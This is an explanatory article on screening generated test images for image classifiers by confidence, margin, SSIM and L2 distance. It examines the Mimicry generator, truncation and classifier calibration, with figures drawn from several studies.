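# Screening generated test images for validity with classifier confidence, output margin, SSIM and L2 distance

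## What makes a generated test image valid

An image classifier is a trained program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or a thousand kinds of object. Developers usually measure its accuracy on labelled pictures that they kept out of training. These pictures are expensive to collect and label, and they rarely cover everything the classifier will receive in use. Software engineers have therefore built test input generators, which make synthetic images meant to expose errors in a trained model. Some of those images show nothing a person could recognise, and an error on such an image is poor evidence about the classifier.

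Testers try to remove these images with a screen, a set of automatic pass-or-fail conditions that an image must meet before anyone looks at it. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) built one from four criteria in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*. Two use the output of the classifier under test. They are confidence, which is the highest class probability, and margin, which is the gap between the highest probability and the next. The other two compare the generated image with a reference image, by structural similarity (SSIM) and by L2 distance, which adds up pixel differences. All four stand in for a human judgement of validity.

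### Class probabilities

The last layer of a classifier computes one raw score for each class. A function called softmax turns the scores z₁ to z_K into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability becomes the predicted label. With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

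Softmax normalizes over the listed classes only, so their probabilities add up to 1 whatever the image shows. It also depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same three probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. The output therefore ranks the classes against one another but does not measure how well the best one fits the image.

### Three families of generator

A tester needs to know the correct label of a generated image to tell whether the classifier got it wrong. Most generators therefore start from a seed, an image or latent vector whose class is known, and change it slightly, assuming that its class stays the same. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, sort the generators into three families by what they change.

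One family of test generators alters pixels directly. DeepXplore, an early example, can paste a small patch of random pixels onto an image, brighten or darken the whole image, or change the values in random squares. It chooses changes that cause a misclassification while activating as many of the network's neurons as possible. Because it only edits existing images, its tests stay close to those images and leave much of the input space untested.

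A generative model learns from a set of pictures how to turn a latent vector, a list of numbers, into a new picture of the same kind. The generator Sinvad adds a random value to one element of the vector and uses the model to produce a picture from the result. Mimicry, the generator that Merabishvili and colleagues used, works with StyleGAN2, a widely used image-generating network. It blends the latent vectors of two classes to find images near the point where the classifier switches between them. More recent tools such as DILLEMA (2025) use diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise in steps.

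The remaining family of test generators works on an explicit model of the domain. DeepJanus converts a handwritten digit into a vector drawing, moves the control points of its curves and turns the drawing back into pixels. This works well when the structure of the image can be specified, as it can for digits. Riccio and Tonella found no workable equivalent for everyday photographs and left DeepJanus out of that part of their experiment.

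The families also fail in different ways. DeepXplore's brightness change turned some seeds almost entirely white or black. Generative models can produce incoherent images from some regions of latent space, and the validity of images from a domain model depends on how well the model describes the domain.

### A definition that rests on people

In ordinary software, an input is valid if it meets the program's preconditions. For example, a function that computes square roots of positive numbers should raise an exception when it receives a negative one. A classifier has no such check. It returns a label from its list for any array of numbers of the right size, so a classifier of animal pictures will label a picture of a car as an animal.

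Riccio and Tonella, who give both examples, therefore consider an input valid if a human who knows the domain can confidently give it one of the task's labels. Validity then depends on the task, so the picture of the car is a valid input for a vehicle classifier. The human must also be confident in the label, so a guess is not enough.

Invalid images are hard to avoid because recognisable pictures are rare among possible ones. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and nearly every combination of values yields noise. Dola (2023), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, compares the realistic images to a thin sheet rolled up inside a larger space. A generator that moves freely through the larger space will soon leave the sheet, and the classifier's output format does not show when this happens.

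To apply the definition, Riccio and Tonella showed people each digit image and let them choose among the ten digits or an option for "not a handwritten digit". Merabishvili and colleagues showed two assessors each image next to its source class and asked a narrower yes-or-no question, "Is this image a valid example of this class?" A clear digit of the wrong class is valid under the first procedure but should get a "no" under the second. Comparisons of the percentage of "valid" images across the two studies have to account for this difference.

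### Realism, distribution and label

Riccio and Tonella distinguish validity from realism. They give the example of a digitally altered dog, which may look extremely odd but is still valid for an animal classifier because it is recognisable as an animal. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) partly disagrees. It has people rate realism separately, on a scale from 0 to 1, but considers stylised or cartoon-like images arguably invalid as test inputs even when the object is identifiable. Merabishvili and colleagues lean towards this view, describing valid images as both plausible and recognisable.

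The dispute is partly about what the test is for. If the classifier will only ever receive camera pictures, an error on a cartoon has little bearing on its use, and a tester may reasonably discard the cartoon. But that is a judgement about relevance, which depends on the deployment, whereas recognisability can be determined without knowing where the classifier will run. A tester can therefore report the two separately, as the 2026 study of diffusion-based generation does. The study counts an image as ambiguous if its evaluators answered "unsure" when asked whether the original label survived, and it treats a high share of such answers as a warning that images may have left the valid domain. This is close to the "confidently" condition in Riccio and Tonella's definition.

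An image is in-distribution when it is statistically similar to the training data. Many automatic validators measure this because a program can estimate it without human help and it often coincides with validity. However, a valid image can be out of distribution. Riccio and Tonella ran DeepJanus on SVHN, a set of colour pictures of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. The resulting vector drawings kept the contours of the digits but lost the colour. Of two validators trained on the original pictures, one rejected all of the drawings and the other accepted 1%, yet people recognised a house number in 61% of the drawings on which two assessors agreed.

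Validators can also accept images that people would call invalid. Some images that Sinvad made from a model of everyday photographs had textures and edges typical of the training data, and both validators accepted them, but people saw an incoherent patchwork with no object in it. Measured agreement between validators and people varies a good deal with the dataset.

The remaining property is label preservation, which means that a generated image still shows the class the generator assumes it shows. All the digit seeds in Riccio and Tonella's experiment belonged to the class "5", and Sinvad turned one of them into what people read as a "1". The result is valid, since anyone can label it, and it looks like a house number. But if the classifier returns "1", it is right, and the generator still records an error because the expected label is "5". A check that only measures how closely an image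 resembles the training data cannot catch this, since a clean "1" resembles that data closely. Measured rates of label preservation vary widely: 9% of Sinvad's valid house numbers kept their label, while *DILLEMA* reports a lost label in only 1 of 300 sampled images.

### What invalid images do to a test result

Generators keep the images on which the predicted label differs from the expected one, and testers count these as failures. An invalid image has no correct label, but it still counts as a failure if the classifier's prediction differs from the seed's class. The count then mixes faults in the classifier with by-products of the generator, and a generator that distorts its seeds beyond recognition can appear better at finding faults than one that keeps its images valid. For this reason, *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) treats an assessment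 as reliable only when people can recognise the error-inducing images as part of the input domain.

Invalid images also distort measures of how thorough a test has been. Testers of ordinary software track coverage, the share of the code that their tests execute. The equivalent for neural networks is neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a set threshold on at least one test image. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) examined how leaving invalid images in the test set affects such measures.

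Dola and colleagues ran three generators against eight classifiers, four for SVHN and four for MNIST, a set of small grey handwritten digits on black backgrounds. DeepXplore and DLFuzz, which adds noise to a seed, each started from 500 random seeds per dataset. DeepConcolic, which adapts a technique for exploring the paths through a program, started from a single seed and ran for up to 12 hours. To sort the output, they trained a separate variational autoencoder for each dataset. This network compresses an image into a short description and rebuilds it, and it assigns a higher probability to images that resemble its training images. They chose the probability cut-off that best separated the real test images from an unrelated dataset, which contained pictures of clothing for MNIST and of animals and vehicles for SVHN. The F-measure, which balances the two kinds of sorting error and is 1 for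 a perfect split, was 0.99 for MNIST and 0.94 for SVHN.

By this standard, an average of 42% of the generated tests were invalid, but the rate depended heavily on the generator and its settings. On the MNIST classifiers, more than 90% of DeepXplore's images with pasted patches were invalid, compared with fewer than 1% of its images with altered squares. For DLFuzz, between 36% and 46% of tests were invalid on three of the four MNIST classifiers, and between 9% and 20% on SVHN. Every test from DeepConcolic fell below the cut-off.

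The clearest evidence on neuron coverage comes from a test on LeNet-1, a network of 52 neurons, using the first 100 valid and first 100 invalid images from each of two generators. With DLFuzz, the valid images activated 24 neurons and the invalid ones 23, so coverage hardly distinguished them. With DeepXplore, the valid images activated 36 and the invalid ones 35, but some of the neurons were different, and the two sets together activated 42. Adding images that the autoencoder had rejected therefore raised coverage from 69% to 81%, though some of that rise may come from doubling the number of images, as there was no comparison with a further 100 valid ones. This could not happen so easily in ordinary software, where validation code catches bad input and any coverage that input adds is limited to that code. A neural network has no separate validation code, so the same neurons process both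 valid and invalid images.

Dola and colleagues report that, across eight classifiers, three generators and four coverage measures, the invalid tests matched or exceeded the coverage of the valid ones 72% of the time. This somewhat overstates the effect, because DeepConcolic yielded no valid tests, so a third of the 96 comparisons had to count towards the 72%. Without those comparisons, the study's tables give 38 cases out of 64, or 59%. The corrected figure still supports the conclusion that aiming for higher coverage does not protect a tester from filling the test set with invalid tests.

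In the 42% figure, "invalid" means improbable under the autoencoder, and no person judged the images. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with another statistical model, PixelCNN++, the share of DLFuzz's MNIST images classed as invalid rose from well under half to 100%. Because the result depends so heavily on the choice of model, it cannot be read as the share of unrecognisable images. Riccio and Tonella later found that people accepted many MNIST images from DeepXplore and DLFuzz that a validator of the same design had rejected, often because of faint background noise.

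Dola and colleagues also tried to prevent invalid tests by adding the autoencoder's probability to the quantity that DeepXplore maximises, which steered the search for errors towards likely images. This gave 5.6 times as many valid tests on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN, and cut the average time per valid test from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. A test again counted as valid if the autoencoder accepted it, even though the same autoencoder had steered the search.

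The study is now dated, since its generators are from 2017 and 2018 and current work has largely moved on to images produced by generative models. But it established that the validity of generated tests needs checking, and later comparisons of automatic validators with human judges build on that result.

### The cost of looking at every image

If validity is a human judgement, the obvious check is to have people look at every image, and some testers do. An article in ACM Queue describes a test with the same three kinds of change that DeepXplore makes, after which the testers removed the unidentifiable images by hand. They reasoned that AI imitates human actions, so an AI system would also fail on an image that people cannot identify. Removal doesn't depend on that claim, and a classifier may well respond to patterns that people miss. The only reason to remove these images is that, without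 a human label, the classifier's answer cannot be checked.

Inspecting images by hand quickly becomes a lot of work. Riccio and Tonella had 1,080 generated images to assess, a small number for generators that can run unattended. They recruited 220 crowdsourced assessors, gave each image to two of them, and added a trivial question to every survey to catch random answers. They discarded the images on which the two assessors disagreed, which made up 24% to 32% of each generator's output for house numbers. In a company, developers must do this work, looking at each failed test to decide whether it reveals a fault. Dola and colleagues warn that a high rate of invalid images may lead developers to abandon the generators.

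One way to reduce human review is to limit how many images people must label. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) describes a validator that learns from a limited number of human labels, and reports its accuracy at several levels of human effort. A screen is a blunter method that applies conditions fixed in advance and sends people only the images that pass. Merabishvili and colleagues list 8,954 sampled seeds across their 24 experimental settings, and their two assessors judged 25 images per setting, 600 in all. The screen accounts for only part of the reduction, since the search also drops seeds for which it finds no change of label. They still kept the human review, arguing that automatic proxies cannot guarantee that an image is a plausible example of its class.

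## How a screen with four criteria works

Merabishvili and colleagues aim to produce boundary inputs, which are images near the point where a classifier switches from one class to another. They start from a source image of a known class and use confidence and margin to check that the classifier recognises it clearly. They then alter the image until the prediction changes, and keep the result only if it still closely resembles the source. They use SSIM and L2 distance to limit how far the search may move from the source.

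The study covers three datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits and Fashion MNIST contains pictures of clothing, both in greyscale at 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures of animals and vehicles at 32 by 32 pixels. The classifiers tested are a small convolutional network for each greyscale dataset and ResNet-18, a larger standard network, for CIFAR-10.

### The generator and its two latent vectors

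The test images come from Mimicry, a test input generator based on StyleGAN2 and introduced in *Deep Learning System Boundary Testing through Latent Space Style Mixing* (Abdellatif, Riccio and colleagues, 2024). In the StyleGAN design that Karras (2019) described, a mapping network turns an initial latent vector z into a second vector w, and a separate network generates the image from w. Mimicry's generators also feed the desired class into the mapping network, so a tester can request a "5" and get an image meant to show one.

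The second vector, w, is used because z is hard to edit. A point halfway between two values of z can produce a picture with features that neither value produces. Features are better separated in w, and the drawing network applies w again at each layer. The early, coarse layers control the object's basic shape, and the later, fine layers control details. A tester can therefore change w at only some layers.

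The generator may not produce the class requested. When asked for a "5", it may produce a malformed "5" or something closer to a "6", and the program records the image as a "5" either way, so the source image needs a check before the search starts.

### Truncation

Merabishvili and colleagues were mainly studying truncation, a setting that pulls each latent vector towards the average one:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

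Here w̄ is the average of w, and ψ is the fraction of w's distance from that average that remains, so a lower ψ means stronger truncation. ψ = 1 leaves w unchanged, and ψ = 0 would give every seed the same average vector. If one entry of w is 1.2 and the average for that entry is 0.2, then ψ = 0.6 moves the entry to 0.8.

Vectors near the average resemble many that the generator was trained on, so they usually give more plausible but less varied images. Merabishvili and colleagues measured variety with LPIPS, which compares two images by the features that a trained network extracts from them. The mean LPIPS distance between images that people had accepted fell from 0.194 without truncation to 0.143 at ψ = 0.5 on MNIST, and from 0.424 to 0.338 on CIFAR-10. To limit this loss of variety, they did not set ψ below 0.5.

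Losing variety can make a set of images score worse even if the individual images look better. *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps" present among independently trained GAN instances* (2023) reports that StyleGAN2 images had a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of about 37 without truncation and about 81 with truncation at ψ = 0.5. FID compares the statistics of a generated set with those of a real one, and lower is better. Because it scores a whole set, it gives little information about whether any single image is recognisable, which is what a screen has to check.

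### The check on the source image

For each seed, the generator first draws a baseline image with no truncation. The baseline passes if it meets three conditions:

- The classifier predicts the intended class, c.
- Its confidence is at least a fixed minimum, p_min.
- Its margin is at least a fixed minimum, δ.

Suppose p_min is 0.8 and δ is 0.5, values chosen only for illustration. A baseline "5" with a probability of 0.90 for "5" and 0.06 for "6" passes both minimums, with a margin of 0.84. A baseline with 0.4 for "5" and 0.2 for "6" fails both, although the classifier still predicts "5".

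The original Mimicry would have kept the second image because it required only a correct prediction. Abdellatif and colleagues use these same two probabilities to show how the classifier's uncertainty can guide the search towards "6". But two of the researchers also independently examined the 2,000 seeds generated for each dataset and kept only those whose validity and class they agreed on. The 2026 procedure describes no such inspection of source images and uses the confidence and margin conditions instead.

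### Searching by mixing classes

One of the two search algorithms, style mixing, blends the source with a rival class. It runs as follows:

1. Draw the baseline image and list the classes with the highest probabilities after the intended one. These are the rivals.
2. For each truncation level, draw a truncated version of the source image.
3. For each rival, take a latent vector of that class, truncated by the same amount, and blend it into the source vector at a chosen set of layers. A weight λ sets the proportion, from 0 for the source alone to 1 for the rival alone at those layers.
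4. Use binary search to find the smallest λ at which the classifier stops predicting the intended class.
5. Record the pair of images if the prediction has changed and the blended image stays within the SSIM and L2 limits, measured against the truncated source. Then stop trying rivals for this seed and truncation level.

Binary search halves the remaining range at every step. If λ = 0.5 changes the prediction, the next value is 0.25. If 0.25 does not change the prediction, the next is 0.375. After ten steps the range is about a thousandth of its original width.

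A small λ is useful because it brings the image close to the boundary and usually keeps it similar to the source. If the smallest change that flips the prediction already breaks the SSIM or L2 limit, a larger one is unlikely to satisfy it. However, binary search is guaranteed to find the smallest λ only if the prediction changes just once as λ increases. If the prediction changes back and then changes again, the search may return a later crossing.

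The first version of Mimicry replaced whole layers of the source vector with layers from the rival, instead of blending them with a weight. It used eight fixed combinations, all of which avoided the coarse layers. Blending allows smaller steps, so the search can stop nearer to the boundary.

### Searching by truncation alone

The other algorithm, which Merabishvili and colleagues call first-flip, uses no rival at all:

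1. Draw the baseline image, and skip the seed if the classifier does not predict the intended class.
2. Lower ψ to the next value in a fixed list and draw the image again from the same seed.
3. Stop at the first value where the prediction changes, and record that image.

Truncation needs no choice of rivals or layers. It works even though it is supposed to make images more typical and the classifier more confident, because that is a tendency across many images and individual seeds can behave differently. Moving towards the average vector may also weaken the features that mark the intended class, if that average covers all classes. The paper does not specify which average the generators use, so this second explanation is tentative.

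In one published example, which shows the method at its best, truncation turned an unusable MNIST image into a usable test. At ψ = 1, the classifier gave the image its intended label, but people judged it invalid. At ψ = 0.55, people judged it valid, and the classifier got it wrong.

### Salvaging seeds that fail

The fixed settings use the same ψ for every seed, with six values from 1.0 down to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. The adaptive setting chooses ψ separately for each seed. It starts at 1.0, then tries 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 until the seed yields an acceptable candidate. A seed whose baseline fails the check gets further chances, and Merabishvili and colleagues call the ones that eventually succeed "salvaged".

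They expected salvaged seeds to lie closer to the boundary, where a small change can flip the prediction. The MNIST result fits that expectation. The adaptive search needed 161 seeds to produce its 25 boundary pairs, compared with 504 without truncation, and 12 of the 15 pairs that people accepted came from salvaged seeds. On Fashion MNIST it needed 169 seeds, while the fixed settings needed between 392 and 718. On CIFAR-10, however, it used 255 seeds, barely fewer than the 275 without truncation and more than twice the 118 at a fixed ψ of 0.5.

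Salvage also makes the screen easier to pass, because a seed that the program tries at nine levels has nine chances to meet the same thresholds. More seeds would pass even if truncation did not make images more recognisable. Needing fewer seeds per accepted image saves computation, but it is weak evidence that the images are better. On all three datasets, people accepted a smaller share of the adaptive images than of those made at a fixed ψ of 0.6.

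The stopping condition for the descent is unclear. Merabishvili and colleagues define the salvage value, ψ*, as the smallest ψ at which the classifier's behaviour is preserved, but the listing for first-flip uses ψ* for the value at which the prediction changes. These conditions are opposites, so anyone rebuilding the tool would have to choose between them.

### Judging an image and judging a change

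Classifier confidence and output margin are computed from a single image, while SSIM and L2 distance measure only the change from one image to another. Most of what the screen can and cannot catch follows from this difference. For example, SSIM and L2 distance cannot be used to tell whether either image shows anything.

SSIM and L2 distance measure how similar an image is to its source, so they can't detect that the source itself is unrecognisable. A smear compared with itself has an SSIM of 1 and an L2 distance of 0, the best possible values, and it still scores well against a slightly altered copy. If a smear becomes the source image, flipped images that are also smears will score better on both criteria.

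| Condition | Image it applies to in style mixing | What the image is compared with | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | Source | The intended class | Must match |
| Confidence | Source | Nothing | At least p_min, value not given |
| Margin | Source | Nothing | At least δ, value not given |
| SSIM | Blended image | Truncated source | 0.95 |
| L2 distance | Blended image | Truncated source | 0.2, scale not given |

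The screen infers validity in two steps. If the classifier recognises the source clearly, the source is probably valid, and if the flipped image hardly differs from the source, it is probably valid too. But if the source is invalid, the similarity limits preserve its faults in the flipped image. The source in the MNIST example above was invalid to people, although the classifier labelled it correctly. The paper does not report the classifier's confidence and margin for that source, so it is unclear whether the source met those two minimums.

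The same example shows the opposite error. Truncation improved the image but also made it different from the invalid baseline. If the program had compared the two, a strict SSIM limit would have penalized the improvement.

The confidence and margin conditions cannot be applied to the flipped image, because the check requires the classifier to predict the intended class and the search records an image only when the classifier predicts another class. Requiring high confidence in the new class instead does not help much. As λ rises, the probability of the intended class falls until another class overtakes it. At the crossing the two probabilities are equal, so the margin is 0, and because all probabilities add up to 1, neither can exceed 0.5. A search that stops just past the crossing therefore returns an image with a confidence of about 0.5 at most and a margin close to 0, so any useful minimum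 would reject the images the search was built to find.

First-flip moves in larger steps, so it can land well beyond the boundary on an image that the classifier labels confidently and wrongly. That image still fails the check because its predicted class is not the intended one. So with either algorithm, no condition in the screen is applied to the final test image on its own, and the human reviewers are the first to judge it that way.

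### How the two kinds of criteria interact

The first Mimicry study gives some evidence of how the similarity limits behave when the source images are known to be good. Abdellatif and colleagues divided their hand-checked seeds for each dataset into 100 that the classifier labelled with a probability below 1 and 100 that it labelled with a probability of exactly 1. They counted the seeds for which Mimicry found a boundary image that met its SSIM and L2 limits in at most 100 iterations. When the new label could be any wrong class, Mimicry succeeded for 85 of the MNIST seeds with a probability below 1 and 24 of those with a probability of 1. On CIFAR-10 the counts were 70 and 0, although Mimicry found boundary images outside the limits for all 100 seeds with a probability of 1.

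The confidence and margin criteria therefore conflict with the SSIM and L2 criteria. A high minimum for confidence and margin selects source images far from the decision boundary. The search then has to change these images more, so the SSIM and L2 limits are more likely to reject the results. The experiment compared sources with a probability of exactly 1 with all the others, so even a source at 0.99 counted as less confident. It therefore shows the direction of the conflict but not what minimum would be sensible.

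Abdellatif and colleagues also asked 17 people to name the class in each image or mark it as unrecognisable. For the less confident seeds, again with any wrong class allowed, the results were as follows:

| Dataset | Valid, within limits | Valid, outside limits | Label kept, within limits | Label kept, outside limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98% | 100% | 97% | 80% |
| Fashion MNIST | 97% | 90% | 77% | 57% |
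| SVHN | 78% | 90% | 68% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 72% | 67% | 49% |

Images within the limits were valid more often on two datasets and less often on the other two. The pattern is clearer for label preservation, which was higher within the limits on every dataset except SVHN. This is roughly what one would expect of criteria that measure change, since staying close to a good "5" helps an image remain a "5". But the questionnaire included only 18 Mimicry images per dataset (36 for CIFAR-10), spread over several configurations. Each percentage is therefore based on a handful of images, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

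### Where the two similarity limits come from

Merabishvili and colleagues apply an SSIM of 0.95 and an L2 distance of 0.2 to every dataset, without a derivation. The same two numbers appear in the first Mimicry study, which is probably their origin, as the 2026 screen cites later work on the same tool. For an original image o and a modified image m, Abdellatif and colleagues required:

SSIM(o, m) > 0.95 and (1 + 0.2) × L2(o) > L2(o − m) > 0

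Here L2(o) is the square root of the sum of the original's squared pixel values, and L2(o − m) is the distance between the original and the modified image. The formula uses 0.2 as a tolerance relative to the original, so the permitted distance is 1.2 times L2(o). This limit is so loose that an entirely black image would meet it. The accompanying text gives another condition, which compares L2(m) rather than L2(o − m) with the same bound. If the 2026 study instead takes 0.2 as the largest permitted distance, its limit is much stricter.

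Abdellatif and colleagues chose the values to tune a search, using a trial on 100 seeds that looked for the best boundary pairs within 1,000 mixing operations. They do not report checking at which SSIM or L2 value people stop recognising an image.

The four works that Merabishvili and colleagues cite for the screen don't yield a limit of 0.95 or 0.2 either. One introduced the Inception Score, which rates a generated set by how clearly a classifier labels its images and how varied the labels are. Another introduced FID. The other two concern precision, which estimates how much of a generated set looks real, and recall, which estimates how much of the real variety the set covers. These measures were designed to compare generators. One of the four works also scores individual images, but with its own measure.

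### Gaps in the published procedure

The study appeared at DeepTest 2026, a workshop held alongside the International Conference on Software Engineering, where Merabishvili and colleagues had eight pages. Lack of space probably explains some of what they left out, but several omissions affect what a reader can conclude about the screen.

The most serious omission is the values of p_min and δ. Without them, readers cannot tell how strict the check on the source images was. A minimum confidence of 0.5 would let through many doubtful images, while 0.99 would be a demanding threshold. Readers also cannot tell how strict the L2 limit was for the flipped images, because its scale is undefined.

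It is also unclear when the similarity check takes place. In the introduction, all four criteria filter the seeds at the start. The listing for style mixing applies SSIM and L2 during the search, but the workflow description applies them afterwards. Another passage requires each truncated source to meet the SSIM and L2 limits itself, which only makes sense if it is compared with an earlier image, presumably the untruncated baseline. The listing for first-flip contains no similarity check. If the program applied none, the images from that search reached the reviewers without any limit on how far they had moved from the baseline. A passage on the study's limitations describes LPIPS as the filtering metric, though everywhere else LPIPS measures variety.

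The study reports no pass rates, although its stated procedure includes reporting screening rates for each truncation level. The closest substitute is the number of seeds used to produce each batch of 25 boundary pairs. On MNIST without truncation, 504 seeds produced 25 pairs, a yield of 5%. The highest yield, 27%, came from first-flip on Fashion MNIST. These yields also reflect seeds lost in the search, so they are not pass rates for the screen. The seed totals are also puzzling, because the stated 20 seeds per class would make 200 for MNIST, but the results list between 448 and 549 for each fixed setting.

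Merabishvili and colleagues also did not run the screen with one criterion removed, or with only one in place. Their results therefore cannot show whether the margin condition rejects any images that the confidence condition would accept, or whether L2 distance adds anything to SSIM. They refer readers to a replication package of scripts, seed lists and logs, which may contain the two missing minimums and the L2 formula. Testing the criteria separately would also require the rejected images and people to judge them.

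## Classifier confidence as a sign of validity

Confidence is the highest of the probabilities p₁ to p_K that softmax gives the classes for an image x:

confidence(x) = max(p₁, …, p_K)

Confidence, the highest of a classifier's K class probabilities, can never be lower than 1/K, because K probabilities that add up to 1 cannot all be smaller than that. A classifier with ten classes therefore returns a confidence of at least 0.1 for any image.

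The main advantage of this criterion is that it takes little extra computation. A tester has to run the classifier on the image anyway, and the same forward pass, a single run from pixels to output, yields the confidence. It also needs no reference image. A minimum confidence, combined with the requirement that the predicted class match the intended one, also removes many samples in which the generator missed its class.

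Confidence is only an indirect sign of what the tester wants to know, which is whether a person could recognise the image. Softmax divides all the probability among the listed classes, so confidence is low only if several classes have similar scores. Standard training does nothing to ensure similar scores for images unlike the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) note in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that softmax uses the exponential function, which turns small differences between scores into large differences between probabilities. Softmax therefore rarely spreads probability evenly, even for images that belong to no class.

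### What a limit of 0.9 means

Suppose the scores for three classes are 4, 1 and 0. The softmax confidence is 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7 + 1), or 0.94, and the image passes a minimum of 0.9. If the program divides every score by 2 before applying softmax, the confidence drops to 0.74 and the same image fails. The divisor is called the temperature, T. Changing T does not change the order of the classes, so the classifier's labels and accuracy stay the same.

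A confidence limit of 0.9 means little until the tester knows how the classifier's confidence relates to its accuracy. A classifier is calibrated if the two match, so that about 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) measured how far common networks are from being calibrated. They sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small colour pictures in 100 classes, the average gap was 16.5 percentage points for a 110-layer ResNet and 4.9 points for LeNet-5, a much smaller, older network. On CIFAR-10, the 110-layer ResNet had an average gap of 4.6 points.

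The large network was overconfident. Guo and colleagues explain this in part by noting that once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, further training can still reduce the loss by raising the confidence. Their remedy, temperature scaling, uses the temperature T that best fits a set of labelled images kept out of training. It reduced the gap of the 110-layer network from 16.5 to 1.3 points on CIFAR-100 and from 4.6 to 0.8 on CIFAR-10.

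The same minimum confidence can be strict for one classifier and lenient for another, depending on how each is calibrated. Merabishvili and colleagues screened images with small convolutional networks and a ResNet-18, and they describe no calibration of any of them. They also did not publish their minimum, p_min, but even with it, a reader would need the calibration of each network to know how strict it was.

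Moving the limit does not fully compensate for a change of temperature. With more than two classes, temperature can also change which of two images has the higher confidence. Take a classifier with ten classes and two images:

- In image A, the top class scores 2 points above one rival and far above the other eight.
- In image B, the top class scores 4.5 points above all nine others.

At T = 1, A has a confidence of 0.88 and B has 0.91. At T = 2, A has 0.73 and B only 0.51, because B's nine low-scoring classes together now hold almost half of the probability. A threshold of 0.9 at T = 1 accepts only B, and a threshold of 0.6 at T = 2 accepts only A.

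Calibration also concerns how often the predicted label is correct, whereas a screen is meant to detect invalid images, which have no correct label. Guo and colleagues assume that the images used to choose T come from the same distribution as those the classifier later receives, which may not be true of generated images. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a 2019 comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse as the data moved away from the training distribution. Calibrating a classifier on real images therefore doesn't guarantee that its confidence is calibrated on generated ones.

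### Unrecognisable images with high confidence

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) is the classic demonstration that a classifier can be confident about an unrecognisable image. The researchers used an evolutionary algorithm that changed images at random and, for each class, kept the image with the highest confidence so far. One version of the search altered pixels independently. The other altered a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce patterns with symmetry and repetition. The researchers had hoped that the images would be recognisable.

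On MNIST, the pixel version needed fewer than 50 generations, or rounds of change and selection, to produce images that the classifier assigned to each digit with at least 99.99% confidence. The images looked nothing like handwritten digits. The classifier was a version of LeNet that mislabelled fewer than 1% of real test digits, so high accuracy on real images did not prevent it from labelling these images with high confidence.

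The second classifier was AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Changing pixels independently was much less effective on this classifier. The median confidence was 22% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had an image with at least 99%. With regular patterns, the median reached 88% after 5,000 generations, similar to the classifier's confidence on real photographs.

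Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because a classifier learns only the boundaries between classes. A class's region can be far larger than the area its real examples occupy, so an image can lie deep inside the region without resembling any of them. Many of their images contained a feature that distinguishes the class, such as a baseball's red stitching on white, but not the rest of the object. People could often see the reason for a label once they knew it. This matters for human review because the two assessors in the 2026 study saw the source class next to each image.

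These images prove that high confidence is not sufficient for validity, but they do not show how often it misleads in practice, because the search that produced them maximised confidence directly. StyleGAN2 learns to imitate real pictures, so confident predictions on images without content should be much rarer among its samples. The risk increases when a program retries a seed until the classifier is confident, as the adaptive truncation setting can do at up to nine levels.

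### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a mathematical reason for part of this behaviour. ReLU networks, a very common type, use units that output 0 for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, it computes the class scores for an input x with a linear formula, Vx + a, where the matrix V has one row per class.

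The theorem assumes that no region's V has two identical rows. Then, for almost every input x, the network's highest class probability at the scaled input αx tends to 1 as α grows without limit.

The proof follows a straight line outwards from the origin. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the line eventually enters one region and never leaves it. There, every score changes at a constant rate, and for almost every direction one class's score grows fastest. Its lead over the others grows linearly with α, so its softmax probability approaches 1. Temperature scaling cannot prevent this, because dividing the scores by T only means that α must be T times as large to give the same lead, ignoring constant terms.

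The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues therefore tested the idea on random noise images. They multiplied each image by the smallest factor that gave 99.9% confidence, then returned the pixel values to the permitted range. On four datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still had a confidence above 95%.

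Unoptimised noise gave less uniform results. The researchers blurred random images and restored their contrast. The average confidence on these images was 0.46 for the MNIST classifier and 0.83 for the CIFAR-10 classifier. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the real test images, almost none of the noise images passed on MNIST, but 82% passed on CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and Gimpel, who used a different network and unblurred Gaussian noise, had found an average confidence of 0.91 on MNIST. A tester therefore cannot use one classifier's behaviour on noise to predict another's.

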